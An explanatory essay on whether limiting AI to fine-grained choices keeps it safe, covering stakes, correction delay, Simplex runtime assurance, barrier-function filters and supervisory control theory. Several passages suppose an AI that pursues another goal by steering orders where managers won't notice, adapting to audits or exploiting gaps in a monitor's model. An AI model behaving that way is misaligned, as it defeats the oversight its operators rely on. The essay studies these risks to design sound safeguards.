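# Limits on safety from giving AI authority only over fine-grained choices

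## The claim and the setting it assumes

When an AI system has authority only over fine-grained choices, people choose the goal, the plan or the list of options, and the AI makes the many small selections needed to carry out the plan. Organisations have long divided work between managers and staff in this way. Control engineers call the version with machines human supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and watches while automation carries out the steps. The arrangement is appealing as a safety measure for AI because it seems to require little trust in the system. If no single selection can do much harm, an unreliable system might still give a reliable result.

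For example, a manager might approve two suppliers, A and B, and a budget of $1 million for the year. An AI system then places 10,000 orders of $100 each, choosing A or B for each. Nobody looks at the orders one by one.

### Terms

A *coarse choice* fixes the goal, the plan or the set of allowed options, and leaves details open. The manager made one by approving A, B and the budget. A *fine-grained choice* settles one detail that a coarse choice left open, such as choosing between A and B for this order. The terms are relative, since the manager's decision is fine-grained compared with the board's decision to be in that business.

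*Authority* is the right to make a decision on someone else's behalf. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a civilisational disaster, distinguishes what a system is permitted to do from what it can actually cause, since software may have technical access well beyond its instructions. Economists make a related distinction between formal authority, the official right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls information and initiative. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support, takes this distinction from Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole and applies it to AI systems that select the options a manager chooses from.

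The *stakes* of a choice are the most that the final outcome can differ between two allowed options, assuming every later choice is a good one. Under that assumption, if U(a) is the value of the final outcome when the AI takes option a now, the stakes are the highest U(a) among the allowed options minus the lowest. The stakes of an order can differ from its price. If the worse supplier costs the firm at most $10 more per order, counting price, quality and delay, the stakes of a $100 order are $10. If a faulty part from B could stop a production line for a day, the stakes of the same order might be many thousands of dollars.

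A fine-grained choice can still have high stakes. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats the granularity of a delegated task as separate from its criticality (how severe the consequences of failure are) and its reversibility (how far anyone can undo the effects). The paper lists deleting a database as an irreversible action, and that can be one small step in a maintenance job. The claim therefore has to assume separately that the stakes are low.

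*Correction delay* is the time, or the number of choices, between a harmful choice and the moment someone can both notice it and change the system. At 10,000 orders a year, the AI places about 830 a month. If a manager reads a monthly report and can switch the AI off the same day, the correction delay is up to about 830 orders.

### The argument

At its strongest, the claim runs as follows.

1. People make the coarse choice. They pick a goal they want and options they can live with, and the AI cannot change either.
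2. Each remaining choice has small stakes compared with the value of the whole.
3. People can see mistakes and correct them before many more choices have gone by.
4. So the whole stays safe: the result ends up close to what it would have been if someone had settled every detail well.

Much of the argument's force comes from multiplying the figures in premises 2 and 3. If each order has $10 at stake and the manager steps in after 830 orders, an AI that always picks the worse supplier costs the firm at most $8,300, which is under 1% of the budget. This limit holds whatever the AI's reason for picking badly, even if it doesn't share the firm's aims and nobody approves individual orders. Alignment theorists call this kind of setting low-stakes.

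Premise 1, by contrast, is meant to keep large disasters out of the AI's available choices. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on securing AI agents, calls for this kind of limit, which it names "bounded delegation". Accountable people decide in advance which actions are reversible, which need review beforehand and which decisions nobody may delegate. The agent works within that policy but does not write it. The paper suggests that for an insulin delivery system, this may mean letting software search for security flaws automatically but handling separately any decision to deploy a change that affects treatment.

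Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* gives the fullest defence of the general idea. Drexler wants some AI models to propose rival plans and others to criticise them, while people give direction and task-oriented systems carry out the steps, each on a schedule and a budget. Drexler's later *Framework for a Hypercapable World* compares this to the way institutions already work: no single person understands everything about a Moon mission, but the spacecraft still arrives. On this view, a system with a bounded task has no reason to gather power, because finishing an assignment on time and on budget is not an open-ended aim. As the essay puts it, "More trust is justified, yet less is required." However, Drexler's proposal also relies for its safety on rival critics and independent monitors, which are not among the four steps above and which a firm with one purchasing AI and a monthly report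 lacks.

Others have proposed milder versions. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) recommends grading authority by risk, with full autonomy for routine work such as data entry and basic customer support, and a human veto over crucial choices, especially where lives are at stake. The European Union's AI Act has a similar exemption for some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task. It is less clear where the leading AI companies would draw the line in their own research. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic is weighing a rule that a person must check and sign off on some decisions as agents do a larger share of that research, but the company has not said which decisions.

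### Why people want it, and a working instance

The plainest reason for people to approve rules instead of every action is that their attention is limited. At one minute per order, checking 10,000 orders takes about 167 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. Organisation theorists call the number of workers one manager can effectively manage the span of control. Tomašev and colleagues similarly ask how many AI agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. An expert who approves a rule instead of each action can oversee more agents.

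Speed matters too. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of how programmers supervise AI coding agents, developers said well-structured plans let agents run for days without interruption, which freed the developers to manage other agents.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers who use coding agents what would make them grant more autonomy. The developers wanted reliability, but more than half of their responses also called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible, which is close to premises 2 and 3. The survey recorded what developers want, not whether those properties keep a project safe.

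The arrangement is also easiest to see in coding agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a plan mode in which it reads the user's files and writes a plan. In most kinds of session, it cannot edit the source code until the user approves. Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point* gives a sample plan for a web page where customers check the status of a claim. The plan names three files, puts the work in order, and lists the tests that will verify it. It also includes a warning that the page must store data temporarily because an existing service accepts only 50 requests a second. Once satisfied, the user can approve each edit by hand or choose auto mode, in which the agent proceeds without routine permission prompts and a second AI model screens its actions. Anthropic warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". Cursor, a rival agent,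 works in much the same way. The user reads the plan, edits it and clicks Build, according to Cursor's *Plan mode* page.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures this division of labour in practice. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) and about 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write). Claude took around ten actions per user message on average, and sometimes more than a hundred.

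These are counts, so choosing which file to edit weighs as much as choosing how to store passwords. The boundary also varies between projects. The sample plan specifies which files will change, while the study classes that decision as execution.

### Three restrictions that are easy to confuse

Someone who says that an AI "only handles the small things" may mean a limit on the size of each action, on the states the system may reach, or on the kind of decision the AI may make. An AI can obey any one of these limits while breaking the others.

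The simplest limit is on size. A *per-action limit* caps what a single action may do, regardless of earlier actions. For example, it might forbid any order above $100. A $50,000 order to supplier A would then be too large, even though it is the right kind of decision. A *cumulative limit* caps the combined effect of many actions over a period, as the $1 million budget does. It also restricts size, but whoever enforces it must keep a running total, which is a fact about the state of the system.

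A restriction on states limits the situations that actions may lead to, whatever the size of each action. For example, the firm might require that the warehouse never exceed its capacity. Five hundred orders in one morning could break that rule even if each was for $100 and went to an approved supplier. In control engineering, the *Simplex architecture* applies this kind of restriction. It lets an unverified controller act until a monitor hands control to a verified backup. Simplex is part of a wider family of methods called *runtime assurance*, which check a system while it runs and step in before it leaves its safe states. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for vehicles and drones that rely on large AI models.

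A restriction on kind limits which questions the AI may decide. It may choose between suppliers A and B, for example, but not decide whether to add supplier C, even for a $100 order. *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026), from the trade publication PYMNTS, reports a similar distinction for company payment cards, where an agent can stay within the card's limit and still make a purchase it had no authority to make. Some makers of safety-critical software already restrict AI by kind. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, found several that confine AI to completing code inside components that people have defined. One respondent from the car industry described low AI authority over the whole system's architecture, moderate authority over building components, and growing authority over reworking individual modules.

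Two bodies of theory deal mainly with kinds. *Supervisory control theory* is the mathematics of how a supervisor keeps a system within a rule by disabling some of its possible events. *Refinement* means replacing a specification that leaves options open with a more definite one that allows only some of those options. For example, "buy from A" refines "buy from A or B".

Many practical schemes consider both the kind of action and its size. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) defines a "delegation envelope", the set of actions that an agent may take alone. An action falls inside the envelope if it passes four tests of its meaning, the evidence for it, the procedure and the institution's rules. The agent must ask at the boundary and escalate or abstain beyond it. Since software often has to guess whether an action passes, a second version of the definition sets a minimum probability of passing,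 which stays the same or rises as the action becomes more severe. For example, a routine $100 order might go through at 90% confidence, while a change to a supplier's bank details would need far more.

A firm can write and enforce a rule about sizes, states or kinds, but none of these restrictions itself limits the stakes. Premise 2 requires the stakes to be small, and whether they are depends on what the permitted actions do in the world.

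### Three sources of harm

The AI might make an *honest error*, where it aims at the right thing but gets one case wrong, such as sending an order to the wrong supplier because it misread a delivery date. It might have a *systematic bias*, such as repeatedly leaning towards whichever supplier is listed first, though no one intended it to. Or it might be in *deliberate pursuit of another goal* than the firm's, and steer business to supplier A on the orders where the manager is least likely to notice.

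AI shoppers do show biases of this sort. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, showed AI models a mock shop page with eight products in two rows of four and shuffled the positions at random. All three models in the main experiment favoured the top row. Claude Sonnet 4 was estimated to be about 3.4 times as likely to choose a product there as an identical one directly below it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 1.4 times. GPT-4.1 strongly preferred the first column, and Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two. Telling the models to ignore position made no significant difference. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the preference switched from the bottom row to the top. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the numbers are dated, but the purchasing example could involve the same type of fault, a consistent bias that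 a routine software update can reverse.

Existing classifications of AI failure do not quite separate the three sources. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ran models on the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into variance, which changes from run to run, and bias, which stays the same. On the models they tested, mostly from 2025, the share of error due to variance grew as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. But their "bias" includes both harmless quirks and hidden purposes, since both shift the model's answers in the same direction every time.

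Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, instead classify harm by whether the AI knew it would cause it. A mistake is harm that the AI did not know it would cause, as when an AI running a power grid overloads a line without knowing that the line needs maintenance. Misalignment is harm that the AI knowingly causes against its developer's intent, and they read "knowingly" so broadly that a learned "instinctive" bias counts. Under either scheme, then, a systematic bias can fall into the same class as deliberate pursuit of another goal. A purchasing manager has reason to distinguish the two, because a bias stays the same when the manager starts auditing orders, while an AI pursuing another goal may adapt to the audit.

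The remedies differ as well. Shah and colleagues recommend addressing mistakes with more capable AI, staged deployment, automatic checks on each action and keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes. They would address misalignment by treating the AI as an untrusted insider, monitoring it and limiting its access. Keeping stakes low is thus already a standard remedy for honest error. The strong form of the claim goes further, since the $8,300 ceiling is supposed to hold whichever of the three is the cause.

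## Simplex: an untrusted controller inside a verified safe region

The $8,300 ceiling depends on how many orders go through before someone steps in. The Simplex architecture, by contrast, can prevent a harm no matter how many actions the untrusted controller takes, because the monitor switches control to the backup while the backup can still keep the system safe.

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described Simplex in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, which built on work at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. Foo's slides on the paper, which share its title, explain the idea with the example of sorting a list. Suppose programmers have proved that a slow sorting method is correct but cannot prove the same for a fast one. They can run the fast method and pass its output through the slow one. The slow method has almost nothing to do if the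 fast one worked, and otherwise it repairs the order, provided no items have gone missing.

Sha argued for a simple backup partly on grounds of cost. In his model, more complex programs have more bugs, and development effort removes them. Splitting a fixed budget across three versions of a program and taking a majority vote therefore usually produces a less reliable system than spending it all on one version. Sha preferred to spend effort on a small core that engineers can check thoroughly. Foo gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose flight control software pairs a sophisticated new controller with one based on the 747's.

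### How it works

The *state* of a system is the set of numbers, such as position and speed, needed to predict what it will do next. At each clock tick, a Simplex system goes through four steps.

1. The advanced controller, which may be an AI, reads the state and proposes an action.
2. The monitor uses a model of the system to predict the state at the next tick if that action goes ahead.
3. If the predicted state lies in the *recoverable region*, the action goes ahead.
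4. Otherwise, the backup controller chooses the action.

Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, compare Simplex to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The student may drive as long as the instructor could still step in. They note that such a system is easy to make safe by never letting the student drive, so the difficulty is in letting the student drive as much as possible.

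The recoverable region is smaller than the set of states that break no rule. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no controller can now prevent a crash. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define the region by two properties:

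- It contains no unsafe state.
- If the system is in the region and the backup acts, the system is still in the region one step later.

They take the largest set with both properties. A smaller one gives the same guarantee, but the backup takes over sooner than it needs to.

The guarantee follows by induction. Suppose the system starts in the region. At each step, either the monitor has predicted that the AI's action will keep the system there, or the backup acts and, by the second property, keeps it there. The system is therefore still in the region after every step. No state in the region is unsafe, so the harm never happens. The proof assumes nothing about the AI, so it holds whether the AI makes honest errors, is systematically biased or deliberately pursues another goal.

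### Finding the region

Engineers often find a recoverable region with a *Lyapunov function*, which assigns each state x a number V(x). This number is zero at the target state, positive elsewhere, and always falling while the backup is in control, a bit like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. Once V is at or below some level c, it stays there under the backup's control, so the set of states with V(x) ≤ c has the second property. The engineer gives the set the first property by choosing c small enough that the whole set fits inside the permitted states. When V is quadratic, the set is an ellipsoid, and Sha used optimisation software to find the largest one that fits.

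Hobbs and colleagues analyse a weight on a damped spring. Its position p and velocity v must both stay between −1 and 1, and under the backup its velocity changes at the rate −p − v. They use the function V = 1.2p² + 0.2pv + 1.1v². Under the backup, V changes at the rate −0.2p² − 2v², which is negative except when the weight is at rest in the centre. The ellipse V ≤ 1 lies inside the permitted square. At p = 0.9 and v = 0.9, the weight is within its limits but outside the ellipse, since V is about 2.0. Moments later it overshoots p = 1, even with the backup in control.

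### A vehicle and a wall

For example, a vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a wall 100 m away. It can accelerate at up to 3 m/s² and brake at up to 5 m/s², and the monitor checks it every 0.1 s. The backup controller brakes as hard as it can. Stopping from speed v takes v²/(2 × 5) = v²/10 metres, so the recoverable region is every combination of speed v and distance to the wall d where d is at least v²/10. At 20 m/s, the vehicle needs 40 m to stop.

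The monitor has to act slightly earlier, because the AI might accelerate fully until the next check. In that time the vehicle would cover 2.0 m and reach 20.3 m/s. It would then need another 41.2 m to stop, or 43.2 m in all. So if the vehicle has held a steady 20 m/s from the start, the backup must take over once it has travelled more than about 56.8 m.

How much the AI may do depends on where the vehicle is. If the AI chooses full acceleration from the start, the monitor allows sixteen such commands in a row. By then the vehicle is moving at 24.8 m/s and is 64 m from the wall. The monitor rejects the seventeenth command, and the backup stops the vehicle 2.7 m short of the wall. If the vehicle were stationary 2 cm from the wall, the monitor would not let the AI accelerate for even a tenth of a second.

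A per-action limit gives no such protection. Suppose a rule forbids any command that changes the speed by more than 0.3 m/s. Each command to accelerate fully for 0.1 s obeys that rule, but if the controller keeps repeating it, the vehicle hits the wall after 3.9 s at almost 32 m/s.

Some commands also matter more than others. While the vehicle is well inside the region, no single command decides whether it crashes, because good driving afterwards can still stop it in time. But at 20 m/s with 41 m left, accelerating for a tenth of a second makes a crash certain, while braking avoids it, even though this command is no larger than the earlier ones. Simplex takes only this choice away from the AI.

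### Retraining the AI and handing back control

In Sha's early versions, an unsafe proposal disabled the advanced controller until someone switched it back on. Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex returns control to the AI automatically and retrains it in the meantime. To stop the two controllers from alternating rapidly, it waits until the system is well clear of the boundary, or until a simulation shows that the AI will not trigger the monitor again soon.

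They tested it on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among twelve obstacles. The backup had to step in during 456 of 10,000 runs. They then tested the neural network without the safety system on 1,000 starting positions, before and after retraining. The number of runs in which it made an unrecoverable move fell from 100 to 8. The number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970, so the network had not become safer merely by staying still.

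A second test used a simulated artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. The backup can only switch the pump off, because the device cannot remove insulin it has already delivered. The monitor therefore has to step in before a dose that would later push blood sugar too low. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the AI. It made an unrecoverable move in all 1,000 test runs at first, but made none after 61 updates.

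They also found that an AI trained behind a safety filter can act unsafely when the filter is removed. They trained an AI to balance a simulated pendulum, replacing each unrecoverable action with the backup's action and training the AI on the replacement. When tested without the filter, the resulting networks took unrecoverable actions in all 1,000 runs. Networks that were instead penalized for proposing such actions took none. An AI's good record behind a filter is therefore weak evidence about how it would behave without one.

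### Checking the backup plan as it runs

Proving in advance that a backup is safe is hard for complicated systems, and *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to do it. The AI proposes one command, and a second unverified program adds further commands that should bring the system to safety. The monitor simulates the whole plan. If the plan stays safe indefinitely, the monitor stores it and carries out its first command. If the plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the monitor carries out the next command from the last plan that passed.

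The induction now runs over stored plans. The system starts with a safe plan, and the monitor replaces it only with another safe plan, so the system always has a safe plan to follow. This holds even if both controllers are wrong, as long as the monitor and its model of the system are correct. Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the AI's commands always go ahead if they are always recoverable and the other controller and the monitor perform as well as possible.

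One test of the method used simulated F-16 fighters that flew towards the centre of a circle from all sides. The starting plan was for every aircraft to fly in clockwise circles forever. Neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for drones served as the second controller. With three aircraft and no monitor, two came within 175 feet of each other. Anything under 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision. With the monitor set to require 1,500 feet of separation, the smallest gap was 1,602 feet. With fifteen aircraft, the unmonitored system caused a collision, and the monitored one kept every pair at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

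That half-foot margin is typical of the method, since the monitor enforces only the limit it is given. In a test with four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the unmonitored networks kept the aircraft 5,342 feet apart, while the monitored system let them pass at 1,600 feet and so fly straighter. Guaranteeing more distance would have required writing it into the rule.

### Changing an action as little as possible

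A switch replaces the AI's action completely. A filter can instead change it just enough to keep the system safe. For the vehicle, let h = d − v²/10, the distance that an emergency stop would leave to spare. The recoverable region is then the set of states where h ≥ 0. A function of this kind is a *control barrier function*, and the filter uses it to limit how fast the margin may shrink. The condition is

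rate of change of h + α(h) ≥ 0,

where the designer chooses α, a function that is zero at zero and rises with h. Among the actions that meet the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the AI's proposal.

If α(h) is h per second, the condition for the vehicle becomes acceleration ≤ 5(h/v − 1). At 20 m/s, this gives the following limits.

| Distance to the wall | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed |
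|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | 3 m/s² (the engine's limit) |
| 72 m | 32 m | 3 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 m | 0 |
| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

This filter intervenes earlier than the switch, which acts at about 43 m, but more gently. A steeper α would make the filter intervene later.

Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, tested a switch and a filter on a simulated 12 kg spacecraft that approached another from almost 10 km away. Its speed limit fell with distance, from about 4.3 m/s at 1 km to 0.2 m/s at contact. The main controller was aggressive and broke the limits when it ran on its own. The switch and the filter both kept the craft within them, whether engineers had worked out the safe region in advance or the computer simulated the craft's path under the backup controller at every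 step.

With the region worked out in advance, the filter took 3.25 times as much computing time as the switch. With simulation at every step, the switch took 11.31 times as much as the fastest version, and the filter took 13.33 times as much. The switch that used simulation also flickered between controllers, a fault engineers call chattering. Dunlap and colleagues recommend filters for real spacecraft where computing power allows, because they interfere least. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) are less keen on filters. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, they argue that filters can also chatter near the boundary, and that conflicting limits may leave a filter with no permitted action.

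### Neural networks on real machines, and a human pilot

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) used neural networks to control two physical systems. They isolated each network from the monitor and backup controller on the same chip, so that a fault or break-in on the network's side could not reach the safety software.

The first system was a pendulum that the network had to keep upright. The monitor calculated a Lyapunov value every 2 milliseconds, switched to the backup when the value reached 1, and returned control to the network once it fell below 0.1. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability and the backup recovered it. To save computing time, the monitor checked the current state, not the predicted next one. Nesti and colleagues accepted this because their ellipsoid was much smaller than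 the true recoverable region, and no problem arose in their tests. Strictly, the induction no longer holds, since one bad command could carry the pendulum out of both the ellipsoid and the recoverable region before the next check.

The other was a rover in a corridor. Its monitor limited the rover's speed to 1.5 m/s and then 1 m/s as obstacles came closer, and finally stopped it. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. They kept the side zones small because larger ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor two metres wide. They reasoned that this was safe because the network could not command more than 1 m/s, but Simplex is meant to work without such assumptions about the AI. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed, the rover weaved but still finished the course.

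The best-known system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), usually monitors a human pilot. It has been on American F-16 fighters since 2014. It predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Hobbs and colleagues describe a flight over Arizona in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out during a turn at almost nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another jet, quickly noticed the dive and ordered the student three times to recover, but could not take control of the student's aircraft. Auto GCAS took over at about the third call and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

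### What the guarantee needs

The proof assumes that the monitor has accurate information about the current state, that its model correctly predicts the next state, that the backup controller works, and that someone has described the harm as a set of states.

**Simplex needs a measurable state.** Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, describes a laboratory at Sha's university where small computer-controlled cars sometimes collided because the camera system misjudged where they were. Crenshaw rebuilt the camera system using the Simplex approach. It then reported cars correctly at least 99% of the time, and the cars stopped when it was unsure of their positions. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) also pairs a learned component with a simpler safe one for perception. A monitor that shares a faulty sensor with the AI can fail along with it, and automation that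 relies on a faulty sensor can itself cause a disaster, as MCAS did on the Boeing 737 MAX. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) therefore requires a safety case to examine shared sensors, power, processors and timing.

**A sound model.** Jäger and colleagues tested this on a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path while they reversed its steering at intervals. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the safety calculation, a monitor that looked one step ahead kept the robot within 0.982 m. On the real robot, the same monitor let it stray by as much as 11.44 m. The equations left out effects such as wheel slip.

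Looking fifteen steps ahead, or 0.75 s, kept the real robot within 0.69 m. Ten steps were not quite enough, with a worst case of 1.11 m. In a later test, a neural network controlled the robot while a monitor looked twelve steps ahead, and the robot stayed within 0.42 m over three runs. The researchers found the right number of steps by experiment, so for the hardware they have test evidence but no longer a proof. Reversed steering is also a crude fault, whereas an AI deliberately pursuing another goal might look for the places where the model is wrong.

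Engineers can allow for some error by computing every state that might follow if noise and disturbance stay within assumed limits. The guarantee depends on those limits being wide enough. Mehmood and colleagues did this computation for seven simulated robots in about 2 milliseconds.

As a safe fallback, a car can stop, an aircraft can circle, and a spacecraft can drift in an orbit that uses no fuel. Each stays safe long enough for people to decide what to do next, though an aircraft will eventually need to land. A fallback that is safe for only a few seconds does not give the region its second property, so the induction fails.

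Harm is easy to define as a set of states when the rule is "stay within 1 m of the path", but other goals are harder to specify, even in driving. According to the *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), most driving monitors focus on collisions, road edges and single manoeuvres, and do not check whether a command still leaves the vehicle able to reach its checkpoints within its remaining budget. Zheng and colleagues call the general difficulty a specification bottleneck. For example, "maintain a safe distance" has no exact meaning until someone settles the context and the exceptions. Some properties also depend on future behaviour or hidden facts that a monitor cannot observe, and some rules are impossible to enforce by watching events as they happen.

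### Office work, software and advice

Some office work has a recoverable region. Suppose the purchasing firm's warehouse can hold 5,000 pallets and now has 3,800, with another 1,000 on order that nobody can cancel. Like the vehicle's momentum, the pallets on order limit what the firm can safely do next. The warehouse has 1,200 empty spaces, but if nothing leaves, the firm can order only 200 more pallets. A monitor could recalculate this limit before each order and reject any order above it, with "order nothing" as the backup. The induction works, so the warehouse never overflows, however many orders the AI places.

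Simplex works here only for one harm, overfilling the warehouse. If the firm also wants never to run out of parts, "order nothing" is no longer a safe fallback. The ordering system also can't measure or reliably predict whether supplier B's next part will be faulty. The AI could choose the worse supplier on every order without bringing the warehouse any closer to its limit.

Software meets more of the conditions. Engineers can inspect a program's files, try a change on a copy, and often go back to the previous version. A deleted database can be restored if a working copy exists elsewhere, although Tomašev and colleagues list deleting a database as irreversible. A monitor could enforce a rule about states such as "Delete only what has a tested copy." But restoring the old version cannot recall a leaked password or an email to a customer.

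It is harder to check whether a change is a good idea than whether a copy exists. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) adapts Simplex to changes that AI agents propose for cloud infrastructure, and treats its assurance about the meaning of a change as probabilistic. Simplex fits engineering calculations better. In *GURU* (2026), AI agents do engineering work under a rules engine, with validated solvers and similar tools as the trusted tier. A solver can check a spacecraft's path because the physics is known, but there is no equation for what a cloud company's customers will need.

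Advice is the worst fit for Simplex because safety depends partly on what the listener believes and will do, which no sensor can measure, and because silencing the AI does not undo what it has already said. *ADMITBench* (2026), a test of industrial advice from language models, borrows Simplex's separation between an untrusted AI and an independent checker but states that it does not inherit the formal guarantee.

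Zheng and colleagues accept much of this, even though they want to put Simplex around the large AI models in vehicles and drones. They point out that if the software misses a pedestrian, the vehicle can hit someone even when every later step of its reasoning is correct. They consider full verification of general-purpose models a remote prospect, and many open-ended tasks "difficult even to specify". They would start with work that has an explicit test of correctness, such as translating code from one language to another, where a separate program can check each result.

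## What a coarse rule guarantees about the steps beneath it

Many rules that people might give an AI concern the order of events rather than speeds and distances. The purchasing firm might forbid any payment before the goods arrive, or any deletion before someone has tested a backup. *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1987) laid the foundations of supervisory control theory, which engineers use to work out whether a supervisor that can prevent only some events can enforce such a rule.

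### Events a supervisor can and cannot prevent

*The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) describes a system by the sequences of events it can produce, such as "order, delivery, payment". A supervisor watches these events and decides after each one which events to disable next. It can refuse an order, but it cannot stop a machine from breaking down or a message from getting lost. Events it can disable are called *controllable*, and the rest are *uncontrollable*.

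The supervisor only prevents events, so something else, such as an AI, can choose among those that remain. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018) explain in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* that the theory's founders avoided the word "controller" for this reason, since a controller normally forces things to happen.

Let L be the set of all sequences the system can produce, K the sequences that the rule allows, and Σᵤ the set of uncontrollable events. Whenever K contains a sequence, it also contains every earlier stage of that sequence. The rule is controllable if

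KΣᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K.

Whenever the system can follow an allowed sequence with an event that the supervisor cannot disable, the rule must allow the longer sequence too. Ramadge and Wonham proved that a supervisor can hold a system to exactly the sequences in K if and only if K meets this condition. When it does, only controllable events can break the rule, and the supervisor disables those. Otherwise, an event that nobody can prevent will sometimes break the rule.

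As with Simplex, the guarantee doesn't depend on the AI's aims, because the sequence stays in K whichever enabled events the AI chooses. But an event is controllable only if the supervisor can stop it. If the AI can also place orders by email, outside the purchasing system, those orders are uncontrollable, even if its instructions forbid them.

### A printer with four states

*Invitation to Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems with Hands-On Python Software Tool* (Cai, 2024) gives the example of a printer that can be idle, working, broken or sold.

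| Event | Change of state | Can the supervisor disable it? |
|---|---|---|
| Start | idle → working | yes |
| Finish | working → idle | no |
| Stop | working → idle | yes |
| Break down | working → broken | no |
| Fix | broken → idle | yes |
| Sell | broken → sold | yes |

Suppose the rule is that the printer must never break down. The supervisor cannot prevent a breakdown once the printer is working, so it has to disable "start". The printer then never breaks down, but it never prints anything either.

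Cai also considers a rule that allows one breakdown but not two. A supervisor can enforce it by disabling "fix" after the first breakdown, so that the owner can only sell the printer. It can also disable "sell", let the owner fix the printer, and then disable "start" for good. The least restrictive supervisor allows both the repair and the sale, and disables only "start" after a repair.

Such a least restrictive version always exists when the supervisor sees every event, though it may allow nothing at all. If two rules are controllable, so is the rule that allows everything either of them allows. Any sequence this combined rule allows is allowed by at least one of the two, and an uncontrollable event cannot lead to a sequence which that one forbids. Combining all the controllable rules that allow only what the desired rule allows therefore gives the least restrictive enforceable one. Wonham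 and Ramadge, in *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language*, showed how to compute it by repeatedly removing sequences until the remaining rule is controllable. For a system with m states and a rule with n states, this takes at most mn rounds.

The largest enforceable rule can be much narrower than the one people had in mind. Suppose the purchasing firm wants no faulty part ever to arrive, and supplier B occasionally sends one. The firm can refuse to order from B, but once it orders, it cannot control which part B sends. It can therefore enforce the rule only by not ordering from B at all, even though the manager had approved B as an option.

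### Getting stuck

A supervisor could satisfy many rules by disabling everything it can. Ramadge and Wonham therefore also require the system to be *nonblocking*, which means that it can always go on to complete its task.

Cai shows how this requirement interacts with the first one, using a warehouse robot that must stay out of a dangerous area. The upper route passes through three other areas before reaching the dangerous one. The supervisor can stop the robot from entering the first or third area, but cannot stop it from moving from the first to the second, or from the third into the dangerous area.

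1. The third area has to go, because the robot could move from there into danger.
2. Without the third area, the second is a dead end, so it has to go as well.
3. The robot can enter the second area from the first without permission, so the first has to go too.

To enforce a ban on one place at the end of the journey, the supervisor disables the robot's first turn, so the robot takes the lower route.

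Nonblocking means that the robot can always finish, but it doesn't guarantee that it will. In a simpler version of Cai's map, the robot could drive back and forth between two areas forever without breaking a rule, and never deliver its item even though it could do so at any time. A supervisor that can only disable events cannot make an AI do the job.

With several agents, what one may do often depends on where the others are. Ramadge and Wonham work out how to keep a cat and a mouse apart in a maze of five rooms, where a supervisor controls every door except one. When either animal leaves its starting room, the supervisor shuts the other in. A fixed list of permitted doors for each animal would either restrict them more or fail to keep them apart.

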